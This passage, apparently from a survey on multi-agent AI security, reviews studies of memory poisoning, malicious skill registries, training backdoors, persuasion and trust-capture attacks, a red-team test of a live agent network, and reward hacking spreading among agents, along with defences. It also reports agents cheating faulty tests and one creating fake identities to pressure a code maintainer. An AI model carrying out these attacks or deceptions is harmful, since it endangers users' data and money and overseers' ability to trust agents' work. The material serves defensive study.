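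3. It sends a summary to the accountant's agent, which saves the summary in a store that other agents search.
4. A third agent searches for Polish penalty clauses and finds that two firms accept them.

The attacker took part only in the first step. The last column of the table above measures this loop as the share of poisoned retrievals that included an entry the system had written or altered after the original attack. Refining the attack text raised this share in all five systems, from a range of 18 to 40 per cent to a range of 37 to 63 per cent. Yang and colleagues had excluded retrieved memories from what the agent saved after each task, so the copies came from the agent's own later work. Systems without this precaution may produce more copies.

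Copies make the claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a legal opinion is wrong one time in ten. If three lawyers work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If two of them copy the third, the chance is still one in ten. A second entry corroborates the first only if its author checked the facts independently, for example by reading the Polish civil code. Having different authors is not enough, since the attacker can supply 25 of them, and honest agents that read the same false entry may all repeat it.

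A record of past success can make false statements even more credible, as Ahn and Chang (2026) found in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*. Teams of three agents debated multiple-choice questions, and a shared memory saved each discussion that led to a correct answer. One malicious agent helped the team with an early question but added a false "correction" that applied only to a later one. When the later question came up, the team retrieved the old discussion, and the malicious agent reminded the others of the correction.

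On questions about common misconceptions, a stored false correction, combined with the attacker's presence in the later debate, turned 79.5 per cent of previously correct answers into the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The stored record alone, with the attacker absent from the debate, succeeded 60.2 per cent of the time. When the attacker made the same correction during the debate without a stored record, it succeeded 18.1 per cent of the time. Some honest agents recognised the evidence for the right answer but followed the record anyway.

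The attacker in this experiment knew the later question in advance, and all the agents ran on a small model, gpt-5.4-nano. The attack was less successful, at 32.5 per cent, on reasoning problems that the agents could solve again themselves. The shop is closer to the first case, because its agent cannot derive Polish legal practice from the contract. A memory that stores whole transcripts of successful jobs should therefore check each statement separately, because a transcript can contain false statements even when its final answer is correct.

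### Poisoned skills and tool descriptions

Criminals have already poisoned a skill registry on a large scale. In January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills for the OpenClaw agent system. It found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), and later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports another team's count of at least 1,184, all from twelve publisher accounts, one of which published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

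An attacker could publish a skill with only a skill file and an account more than a week old. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and inflated their download counts and ratings to rank higher. Since accounts were free, a limit on new skills per account would only have slowed the attackers down.

A malicious skill can keep doing harm after the user stops using it. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes one that only had to run once to make every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called the skill again. Uninstalling such a skill is not enough unless the user also undoes whatever it changed.

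*SkillGate* (2026) argues for screening skills before installation, because an agent loads them persistently. Checking each action as the agent attempts it seems to work less well against malicious skills than against other attacks. Ge had language models compare each proposed tool call with the user's task. The models blocked 93 to 98.5 per cent of harmful calls from injections and poisoned documents. For malicious skills, the models with a usable balance between missed attacks and false alarms blocked only 75 to 94 per cent. False alarms are also a burden when attacks are rare. If 1 per cent of calls were harmful, only 22.7 per cent of the calls blocked by the best locally run model would be harmful, so staff would review more than three harmless calls for each attack.

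Tool descriptions also persist, because an agent may reread them whenever it considers the tool. Kraishan found that about half of the multi-version servers in the MCP registry had changed what they advertised, so a single check at installation soon goes out of date. The shop's software could store a hash of each description the owner has approved and disable the tool if the text changes, but the owner would then have to review many harmless updates.

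### Few poisoned documents, and a surprise about clean ones

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a name. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents could create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the training set contained. In a set of ten million documents, 250 is 0.0025 per cent. If the example network pooled its members' documents to train a shared translation model, each of the attacker's 25 identities would need to submit only ten poisoned documents.

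Other kinds of training seem harder to poison. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr of models trained on human preferences between answers. Poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the preferences did not create a backdoor that worked on every prompt. But an attacker could reach that share if a registry trains its routing model on customers' ratings. With 1,000 ratings, 5 per cent is 50, or two from each of the attacker's identities. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that benchmarks can be poisoned too. If agents trust one another based on scores in a shared test, an attacker who corrupts the answer key can make bad agents look reliable.

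Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, as Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered 72 per cent of questions from "Michael" in German, and none from anyone else.

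In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it settles on the task, which is the larger feature, and the effect disappears in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the hidden trait that gets through is

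*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*c)),

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*c the number of clean ones, and *q* their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76 per cent.

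The effect also appeared in more worrying behaviour. A model trained on examples of cheating, together with a prompt that asked it to cheat, gave harmful answers to 6.7 per cent of general questions under that prompt. Mixing in honest examples raised this to 15.7 per cent. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data for the full effect, and when general instructions replaced the number lists, the model produced no German. The experiments used only an image classifier and two small language models, so the effect may differ in large language models. But a network that tests each member's data separately before combining it could approve a batch that becomes harmful only when mixed with the rest.

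### When one party supplies half the contributions

In joint training, participants often keep their data private. Each one trains a copy of the model and sends back a proposed change to every weight, and a coordinator combines the proposals. A mean of the proposals is as easy to distort as a mean of ratings, so designers use robust aggregation, which limits the effect of extreme proposals, for example by taking the median for each weight.

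Suppose all 125 agents in the example network take part and the attacker's 25 identities all propose a very high value. The median is the 63rd value from the bottom. The lowest 100 values are honest, so the median is the 63rd honest value instead of the midpoint between the 50th and 51st. The attacker shifts the weight, but only within the range that honest participants proposed. But small shifts can add up over many rounds of training.

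Now suppose only 20 honest firms handle Polish contracts and train a model for that work. The attacker's 25 identities are a majority of the 45 participants, so the median is one of their values and the attacker can set every weight. Twenty fake identities would also be enough, because with an even number of proposals the median is the average of the middle two, and the attacker would supply one of those.

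Counting principals instead of identities reduces the attacker to one proposal in 21, if the coordinator can link the identities to their owner. The median can also discard what honest members have learned. If only three of the 20 firms have seen contracts written under a new Polish law, the other 17 will outvote them on what the model learns about it.

### Controlling what enters and what spreads

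The simplest protection is to restrict who can write what. The shop's software could allow only the owner to save standing preferences, approved suppliers and payment accounts, and store everything else as a report from a named source. This works even if the language model cannot detect false information, but the agent learns less from experience and the owner has more to type.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve defences against poisoned entries that an agent may save, using 1,227 cases and ten models. Some cases used a single false record. Others split the poison across several harmless-looking records, or used a record that stayed dormant until a particular kind of task came up. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

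| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant | Clean tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each record before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| More weight for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94.0% |
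| Consistency, source and unusual-record checks combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

A check before saving examines one record at a time, so it misses a lie split across records that each look harmless, such as "we use two legal agents", "the second is faster" and "urgent contracts go to the faster one". Combining the checks helped most and lowered accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point.

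An attacker who knows the defence can plant false beliefs more often. Pulipaka and colleagues gave assistants carefully refined instructions to refuse memories from outside documents, which cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false beliefs to 6.2 per cent. After the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions, the rate rose to 64.6 per cent.

Source records let a system check an entry later, whenever it is about to spread. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records each entry's origin and the entries it came from. It checks an entry when an agent writes it, retrieves it, moves it from private to shared memory, or reuses it from another agent. It quarantines suspicious entries, which stay stored but which agents cannot use.

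In one test with Gemma models, 65 per cent of tasks succeeded when the system checked data only at retrieval, and 88.4 per cent succeeded when it checked at all four points. In another test, removing the check on data moving into shared memory did more harm than removing any other check, which fits the fact that shared stores expose agents the attacker never reached. When there was no attack, the full system changed success rates by between −1.5 and +7 percentage points.

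Much of that protection depended on feedback that the shop would not have. The software lowered its trust in entries after wrong answers, and the evaluation supplied the correct answers for comparison. Without that feedback, success fell from 88.4 to 67.7 per cent. The system also assumes that source records are accurate. In the example network, each operator writes its own records, so a hostile agent can attach a false origin to a false entry and sign both.

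Independent corroboration depends less on other parties' records. Before relying on the remark about penalty clauses, the shop's agent could ask a second lawyer who has not seen the first opinion. At $20 per opinion, the shop would not do this for every note, but it could for any that would lead its agent to skip a warning or approve a payment. An auditor who only reads the old discussion is a weaker substitute. When Ahn and Chang added one to their teams, the success rate of the attack on medical questions fell only from 79.1 to 67.2 per cent, because little in the transcript exposed the false medical claims.

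### Removing poison after the fact

A versioned store keeps earlier states of a memory so that its operator can go back to one. Suppose the shop's agent saves 20 notes a day and the owner discovers the false remark after 30 days. Restoring the version from before the remark removes it and everything based on it, but also discards about 600 notes, most of them sound. Source records allow a more selective recovery:

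1. Stop the agent from writing, and block the false entry.
2. Find every later entry that came from it, directly or through other entries.
3. Restore the last version from before the false entry arrived.
4. Add back the later entries that do not depend on it.
5. Warn the agents that received work based on it, and review the decisions it influenced.

Skipping the second step could make the other steps ineffective. In the tests on A-MEM, 63 per cent of poisoned retrievals included a later copy, which would have survived if the operator had deleted only the original.

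The best evidence on recovery is encouraging but comes from easy conditions. When Gao and colleagues removed the poison from what an agent had retrieved, 89 to 96 per cent of the corrupted answers became correct. The rate was lowest when the poison was split across several records, all of which had to be removed. But the researchers had planted the poison themselves and knew exactly what to remove. A shop owner would first have to notice that something was wrong, and could not reach the copy in the accountant's store or recover money already paid under the penalty clause.

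To roll back a jointly trained model, the coordinator can return to a version from before the attacker joined and repeat all the training since then without the attacker's contributions. It must first identify whose contributions to leave out. If the backdoor arose as Clarke and colleagues describe, training a test model on each participant's data separately might not reveal the attacker, because the poisoned data would have little effect without the other participants' clean examples.

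## Recognising soft capture of beliefs, checks and norms

Soft capture may leave an operator with nothing to delete, unlike a poisoned memory, because an attacker can gain lasting influence through ordinary messages, valid keys and decent work. The example network has five routes to soft capture, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Route | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
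| Persuading peers | The attacker's agents keep insisting that one translator is the only safe choice | Experiments on groups of four to eight agents |
| Taking over checks | An agent that wants a second opinion gets it from another of the attacker's identities | A test on a company's live internal network |
| Drawing work through high scores | Good ratings bring jobs, and jobs bring more ratings | Fake ratings are common on live registries, but the loop is a forecast |
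| Setting habits | Translators stop proofreading because others stopped and still got paid | Experiments on up to 256 agents, and one reported incident |
| Controlling shared infrastructure | Every agent relies on a ranking service that the attacker owns | A forecast |

### How one stubborn agent moves a group

An attacker can persuade agents without planting a command. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release about the "stubborn neighbors" study, Samira Abedini explains that the attacker keeps arguing for its position through the normal channels.

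To predict when this works, Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists introduced in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. Each agent has a belief between 0 and 1, such as its confidence that a certain translator is the best choice. In every round, it mixes its first opinion with its neighbours' current views:

new belief = *s* × first opinion + (1 − *s*) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs.

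The weight *s* measures stubbornness. Abedini and colleagues use a fuller version in which an agent also gives weight to its own latest belief, which makes its beliefs harder to change.

Suppose the 100 honest agents all start at 0, and the attacker stays at 1 whatever anyone says. Each honest agent gives weight *w* to the attacker and 1 − *w* to the average honest view. If the honest agents settle at *x*, then another round must leave *x* unchanged:

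*x* = *s* × 0 + (1 − *s*)[*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*)*x*].

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (1 − *s*)*w* / (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*)).

If agents treat all 125 identities equally, the attacker's 25 have a combined weight of 0.2. With *s* = 0.1, the honest agents' belief settles at 0.18/0.28 = 0.64. This is far higher than the attacker's weight because honest agents are also influenced by one another, and the attacker has already shifted the others' beliefs. Their belief reaches 0.18 after one round, 0.31 after two and 0.62 after ten.

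An agent that acts on whatever it thinks more likely than not would now follow the attacker, and so would the other 99, since they are identical in this example. The attacker pushes their belief past one half when (1 − *s*)*w* exceeds *s*, which takes only 13 identities when *s* is 0.1. If the network limits each principal to one vote, *w* falls to about 0.01 and the honest agents' belief settles at 0.08.

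| Weight on first opinion, *s* | 25 separate votes (*w* = 0.2) | One shared vote (*w* ≈ 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The top row shows the extreme case, where agents have no attachment to their first opinion. One stubborn agent eventually wins them all over, however little weight it has. With one vote in about 100, it needs some 70 rounds to move them halfway to its opinion.

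A limit on votes also fails when agents rely on only one source. If all 100 took their views on translators from a single ranking service, an attacker who owned it would need just one identity to make *w* equal 1, and the agents would settle at 0.9.

### Testing the model on language models

Abedini and colleagues had groups of four to eight agents, one of them hostile, discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half the questions tested common sense, and the other half asked which software tool suited a request, much like the shop's choice of translator. The researchers gave the hostile agent a random wrong answer to defend, then measured how often honest agents abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one.

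In groups of six agents, the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the attacker was at the centre and the others could talk only to it. The rate was 33 per cent when all the agents could talk to each other, and 24 per cent when an honest agent was at the centre. These are averages over six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Adding honest agents generally helped but could not fully overcome the advantage of the central position.

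After the researchers fitted the equation to the early rounds, it also explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in beliefs over the last three rounds, depending on the model and task. But they had to fit the weights to conversations that had already taken place. The example's value of 0.1 for *s* is an assumption, and nobody has tested whether the equation holds for 100 agents.

### Adjusting trust, and gaming the adjustment

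One remedy is to make every agent more stubborn. This generally lowered the attacker's success, but stubborn agents also ignore correct advice and may never agree with each other. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the weight of unreliable agents only.

1. All agents answer ten warm-up questions to which the system's owner knows the answers.
2. The owner squares each agent's accuracy to get its trust weight, so an agent that was right 80 per cent of the time gets 0.64.
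3. The owner attaches the weight to each message from that agent, and tells the recipients to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.
4. In one version, the owner also checks answers on a random fifth of the later questions and updates the weights.

An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

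| Model | No defence | Warm-up only, ordinary attacker | Warm-up only, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and later checks, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up alone made an adaptive attacker far more dangerous, because the owner had told honest agents to believe it. Later checks removed most of that advantage, but with three of the five models the adaptive attacker still did better against the full defence than an ordinary attacker did against no defence.

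The defence also needs an owner who sets everyone's trust weights and knows some of the answers, but the example network has no such owner. The shop could run a private version by occasionally sending out a contract that a human it trusts has already translated. An attacker could still evade the tests by lying only about matters they don't cover, such as which lawyer to hire.

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) proposes another approach, a protocol in which agents may discuss anything but can revise a belief only on evidence that others can audit. Repeating a claim is therefore not enough to change a belief. The paper separates whether evidence is authentic from whether it applies to the case. The second question is harder for the shop. For example, a genuine extract from the Polish civil code may have no bearing on the shop's penalty clause.

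A plain warning can help too. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied goals that agents spread by openly persuading one another. Persuaded agents wrote the goals into files, so the goals survived when the agents' working context was cleared. The goals did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

### Microsoft's test of a live network

Those experiments used short discussions between agents with no history. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a human, had built up weeks of conversations and reputations. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Every few minutes, a timer activated them to post in forums, exchange messages, trade or vote on one another's posts. The platform already enforced a half-hour gap between posts and restricted tools for agents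 with low scores.

The researchers first tested propagation by sending one agent a message, framed as a relay game, that asked for its owner's private wallet data and told it to pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then came back to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. It used over 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for. This was a self-copying injection like those described earlier rather than soft capture, since its influence ended when the message stopped.

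The next attack targeted an agent's reputation by getting other agents to amplify a false warning about it. The researchers manipulated a trusted agent into posting the warning, then nudged a few others to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker, and the trusted agent's owner had not approved the post.

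In trust capture, three fake identities with official-sounding names each wrote to a victim about an audit that did not exist, and each named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. An agent cautious enough to check the story was therefore checking it with the attacker. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds, then named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised the conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, which could let the attacker influence it long after the exchange. Three identities were enough, so the attacker in the example network could run eight such groups at once.

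The fourth risk was invisibility. The attacker told a go-between that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report on that agent's set-up. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and the target never saw anything the attacker had written. Over five messages, the target revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed everything on.

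Some agents also showed early signs of resistance. Several refused the false audit, and one observed that "a chorus is not a credential". A few began posting security warnings without being asked. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but an attacker could use the same mechanism, since one agent's text became a rule for many others. A manifesto that recommended a particular "trusted auditor" might have spread just as well.

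These are case studies, and apart from the six out of six in the relay test, Microsoft Research gives no success rates, reporting only that "many" agents fell for the false audit. It could reconstruct the attacks because one company ran the platform and kept the logs. Its proposed controls include limits on hops and message rates, quarantine for suspicious messages, tests of whether supporting witnesses are independent, and records of who told whom what. Most of these controls need a platform operator, but the shop's agent can at least choose who gives it a second opinion and refuse any referee the claimant names.

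Human checkers can be targets too. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a test. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

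Norms can also drift when nobody is attacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could still cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned its expected answer.

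When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but weren't given the sentence.

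Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere. In another study cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

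An accepted cheat may spread because other agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass, and the evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Catching bad work is therefore not enough to stop it spreading through a network if other agents can still see it.

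Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled submissions of six neighbours. The share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12 per cent.

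The effect of warnings depended heavily on timing. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it had already labelled the cheat as accepted.

In the shop's network, payments and ratings serve as labels of acceptance. If customers' agents accept any translation that arrives on time, translators may learn from one another's public records that proofreading is unnecessary. An attacker with 25 identities could start this by having one deliver careless work and the other 24 accept it, though nobody has tested this attack.

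The experiments are strong evidence that such a habit can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it lasts beyond the task that produced it. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The experiments also covered only programming tasks that an agent could not pass honestly, and about four fifths of the agents ran on a single model.

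Similar drift has occurred outside these experiments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents trying to beat a test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and developed their own management rules. The attack was not part of their assignment.

Agents sometimes push back against one another without a moderator. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, searched 39,026 Moltbook posts for phrases that tell readers to do something, and classified 5,712 replies. The more such phrases a post contained, the more likely a reply was to caution against it, with the odds rising by about 14 per cent for each standard deviation. However, agents that received a correction did not measurably alter their later posts. At least 85 per cent of the posts in the archive have no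 replies.

### Scores and infrastructure that favour whoever is ahead

High scores can become self-sustaining, which Reid and colleagues call reputation capture. Agents with good standing attract more work, which earns them more ratings and entrenches their position "regardless of underlying quality".

Suppose five equally good translators have 20 ratings each, and customers choose among them in proportion to their number of ratings. Each gets a fifth of the work. If one translator uses spare identities to add 24 fake ratings, it has 44 of 124 ratings and gets 35 per cent of the work. Over the next 100 jobs, it can expect about 35 real ratings. If someone then deletes the fakes, it still has 55 of the remaining 200 ratings, all of them real, and gets 28 per cent of the work. If customers instead always choose the translator with the most ratings, it wins all 100 jobs and has 120 ratings after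 the fakes are deleted, against 20 for each rival.

Nobody has measured this loop on a live registry. Reserving some jobs for unproven agents would weaken it. Reid and colleagues also suggest ceilings, redistribution or a reset. They consider these most practical for things the infrastructure already records, such as reputation scores.

No one has yet observed capture of shared infrastructure at scale, but Reid and colleagues argue that influence over registries, rankings and conventions can reinforce itself. A successful agent earns money, buys more computing power, becomes more capable and earns more. An informal convention may also become hard to change once enough agents follow it, even after the agents that introduced it have left.

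Some of the conditions for soft capture are already present. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents built a public contact page for other agents, wrote its rules of interaction and registered themselves in outside directories. Agents are therefore beginning to build infrastructure that other agents use. This alone does not amount to capture, because the builders may have no lasting control over the infrastructure.

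### Three indicators to track

The simplest indicator is the share of tasks that go through one principal. Counting by identity would miss the concentration if one principal ran 25 identities that each handled 2 per cent of translations, which together make up half the market. The share of agents that consult one ranking service also matters, because the service can direct work without doing any. For beliefs, Abedini and colleagues measure how far the group's final view moves when the attacker's opening view moves by one unit. In the worked example, the honest agents' final view moves by 0.64, more than three times the attacker's weight.

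A second indicator is that checkers miss the same errors more often than they would by chance. Suppose the shop's owner plants one error in each of 200 test documents and sends them to two checkers, each of which misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about two of the same errors, so the second checker would catch about 18 of the 20 that the first missed. If they miss 15 of the same errors, the second checker catches only five.

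Common ownership can cause this, and so can a shared model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, other copies are likely to follow. It recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. In an open network, however, the shop can't verify which model a stranger's checker runs on.

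The third indicator is what changes when one party is removed. The shop could have its agent repeat 50 past choices of supplier with the ranking service hidden. Language models vary from run to run, so the agent should also repeat the choices with the ranking visible. If 30 choices change without the ranking and five change with it, the ranking probably determines about half of the shop's choices of supplier. The same test works for a persistent adviser, a reviewer or a group of raters with one owner.

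Each participant can calculate these figures only for its own dealings. Reid and colleagues describe a proposal to map which agents influence which others across a whole population, but the infrastructure to do this in open networks does not exist. An attacker that hides that its identities share an owner would defeat the count by principal, though the tests of joint errors and of removal could still reveal its influence.

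### Telling capture from earned popularity

No measure of concentration can distinguish capture from a lead earned by good work. Persuasion poses the same problem. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an expert who holds to a correct answer looks exactly like a stubborn attacker, so a network that silenced stubborn agents would silence the expert too.

The difference is whether influence follows quality. For the 30 choices that changed, the shop could order a short sample from both translators and have a reviewer compare them without knowing which one the ranking preferred. If the ranking's choice wins about half of the comparisons, the ranking is no better than the shop's own judgement. It would win 20 or more by chance only about one time in 20, so 24 wins would be good evidence that its influence reflects quality. At $20 a sample, the test costs $1,200 plus the reviewer's time, which is a lot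 for one shop but reasonable for a group of customers.

The comparison also has to record who benefits, because a ranking that favours the company can still recommend good translators. If 25 of the 30 changes sent work to translators the company owned, that would be a warning sign even if no customer had received a poor translation.

Earned influence should shrink when the work gets worse or a better competitor arrives. If a translator's quality drops for six months but its share of the work does not, something other than quality is sustaining that share. The cause may be innocent, such as customers' reluctance to switch, but an attacker could now buy or exploit the translator's position.

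The shop therefore does not need to determine the motive before it acts. Excluding a popular translator on suspicion would punish success and might leave the shop with worse translations. The shop can instead keep a second ranking service and occasionally send a job to a supplier that neither service recommends. These measures cost little if the leader is honest and give the shop alternatives if it is not.

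## Testing defences and deciding when the threat model is adequate

The shop's owner needs evidence that a second ranking service, a spending limit and a cautious agent work together against someone trying to defeat them, and that they don't stop ordinary business. The owner can test this in six steps.

1. Measure how well the network does its ordinary work with no attacker.
2. Attack one layer at a time, such as the registry, the messages or the memories, and keep the rest honest.
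3. Combine attacks, including those that did little alone.
4. Show the attacker the defences and allow many attempts.
5. Change the network's shape, the agents' roles and the models they run on.
6. After every run, record the harm, the false alarms and the ordinary work that the defences prevented.

Without a baseline of runs with no attacker, a tester will blame the attacker for failures that would have happened anyway. Chugh and colleagues had agents on GPT-5.4 use a group chat to arrange a meeting between a professor and five teaching assistants. When all the agents were honest, six of ten runs succeeded. When one teaching assistant's agent kept making excuses, one of ten succeeded. About four of the nine failures in the attacked runs would probably have occurred without an attacker.

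Testing each layer separately shows which defence is stopping an attack. Chu argues formally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another, so a good memory filter gives no protection against fake ratings. Chu's survey combines seven layers with four timescales. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, although researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven.

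Combined attacks can do more damage than separate ones even when every defence works as well as it did alone. Suppose each hostile agent that handles a task has a 4.2 per cent chance of successfully injecting an instruction, the overall rate Paul and Nandy reported with four defences in place. If 20 per cent of hops go to the attacker, about 4 per cent of five-hop tasks will contain a successful injection. If fake ratings raise the attacker's share of hops to 50 per cent, the figure rises to 10 per cent.

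### What ACIArena measured

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark covering attacks in which one compromised agent exploits other agents' trust to spread malicious instructions. It combines three places to attack with three goals. The attacker can plant text in what an agent reads, rewrite the profile that defines an agent's role, or alter messages between agents. The attacker's goal may be to hijack the system (for example, to make it contact an outside address), disrupt the task, or steal secrets such as access keys.

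The researchers developed 28 attacks and paired them with tasks in mathematics, coding, science and medicine, producing 1,356 test cases. They chose hard tasks that divide naturally into parts, because on an easy task one honest agent could succeed alone and hide the damage. An automated process rewrote each attack repeatedly and selected versions that looked ordinary and did the most harm. Every test had exactly one malicious agent.

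The table gives the coding results for all six systems, using GPT-4o-mini. The last three columns show how often attacks with each goal succeeded.

| System | How its agents work | Ordinary tasks solved | Hijacking | Disruption | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | Role-play, with a critic | 14% | 20% | 59% | 26% |
| AutoGen | Role-play between user and assistant | 51% | 81% | 91% | 78% |
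| AgentVerse | A team that includes a critic | 58% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
| MetaGPT | A fixed software production line | 51% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| Self Consistency | Several answers, combined into one | 53% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| LLM Debate | Agents criticise one another's answers | 54% | 100% | 87% | 80% |

CAMEL solved only 14 per cent of the tasks with no attacker, and An and colleagues suggest that it looks safest because it often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions too. AgentVerse is a better example of resistance because it solved the most tasks and still blocked about half of the hijacking and disruption attempts. The researchers credit its critic for this resistance. Coding tasks were especially vulnerable. On medical questions, hijacking succeeded in 0 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the system.

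An and colleagues also measured how far attacks spread, giving more weight to successful attacks that began further from the final answer. CAMEL's critic communicates in only one direction, which limited the spread. Malicious text travelled further in AgentVerse, whose critic exchanges many messages with the other agents.

Safety depended on the agents' roles as well as the connections between them. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the connections fixed and changed the role descriptions, and an attack that nearly always succeeded with one set of roles mostly failed with another. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also resisted attacks better than GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and the study excluded newer ones because of the cost of testing.

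### How the defences fared outside their original settings

An and colleagues then added defences to three of the systems on coding tasks. These are the results for MetaGPT.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks solved | Hijacking | Disruption | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| Small trained detector | 26% | 91% | 87% | 61% |
| Markers around outside text | 19% | 67% | 82% | 60% |
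| Repeating the user's task ("sandwich") | 51% | 10% | 0% | 72% |
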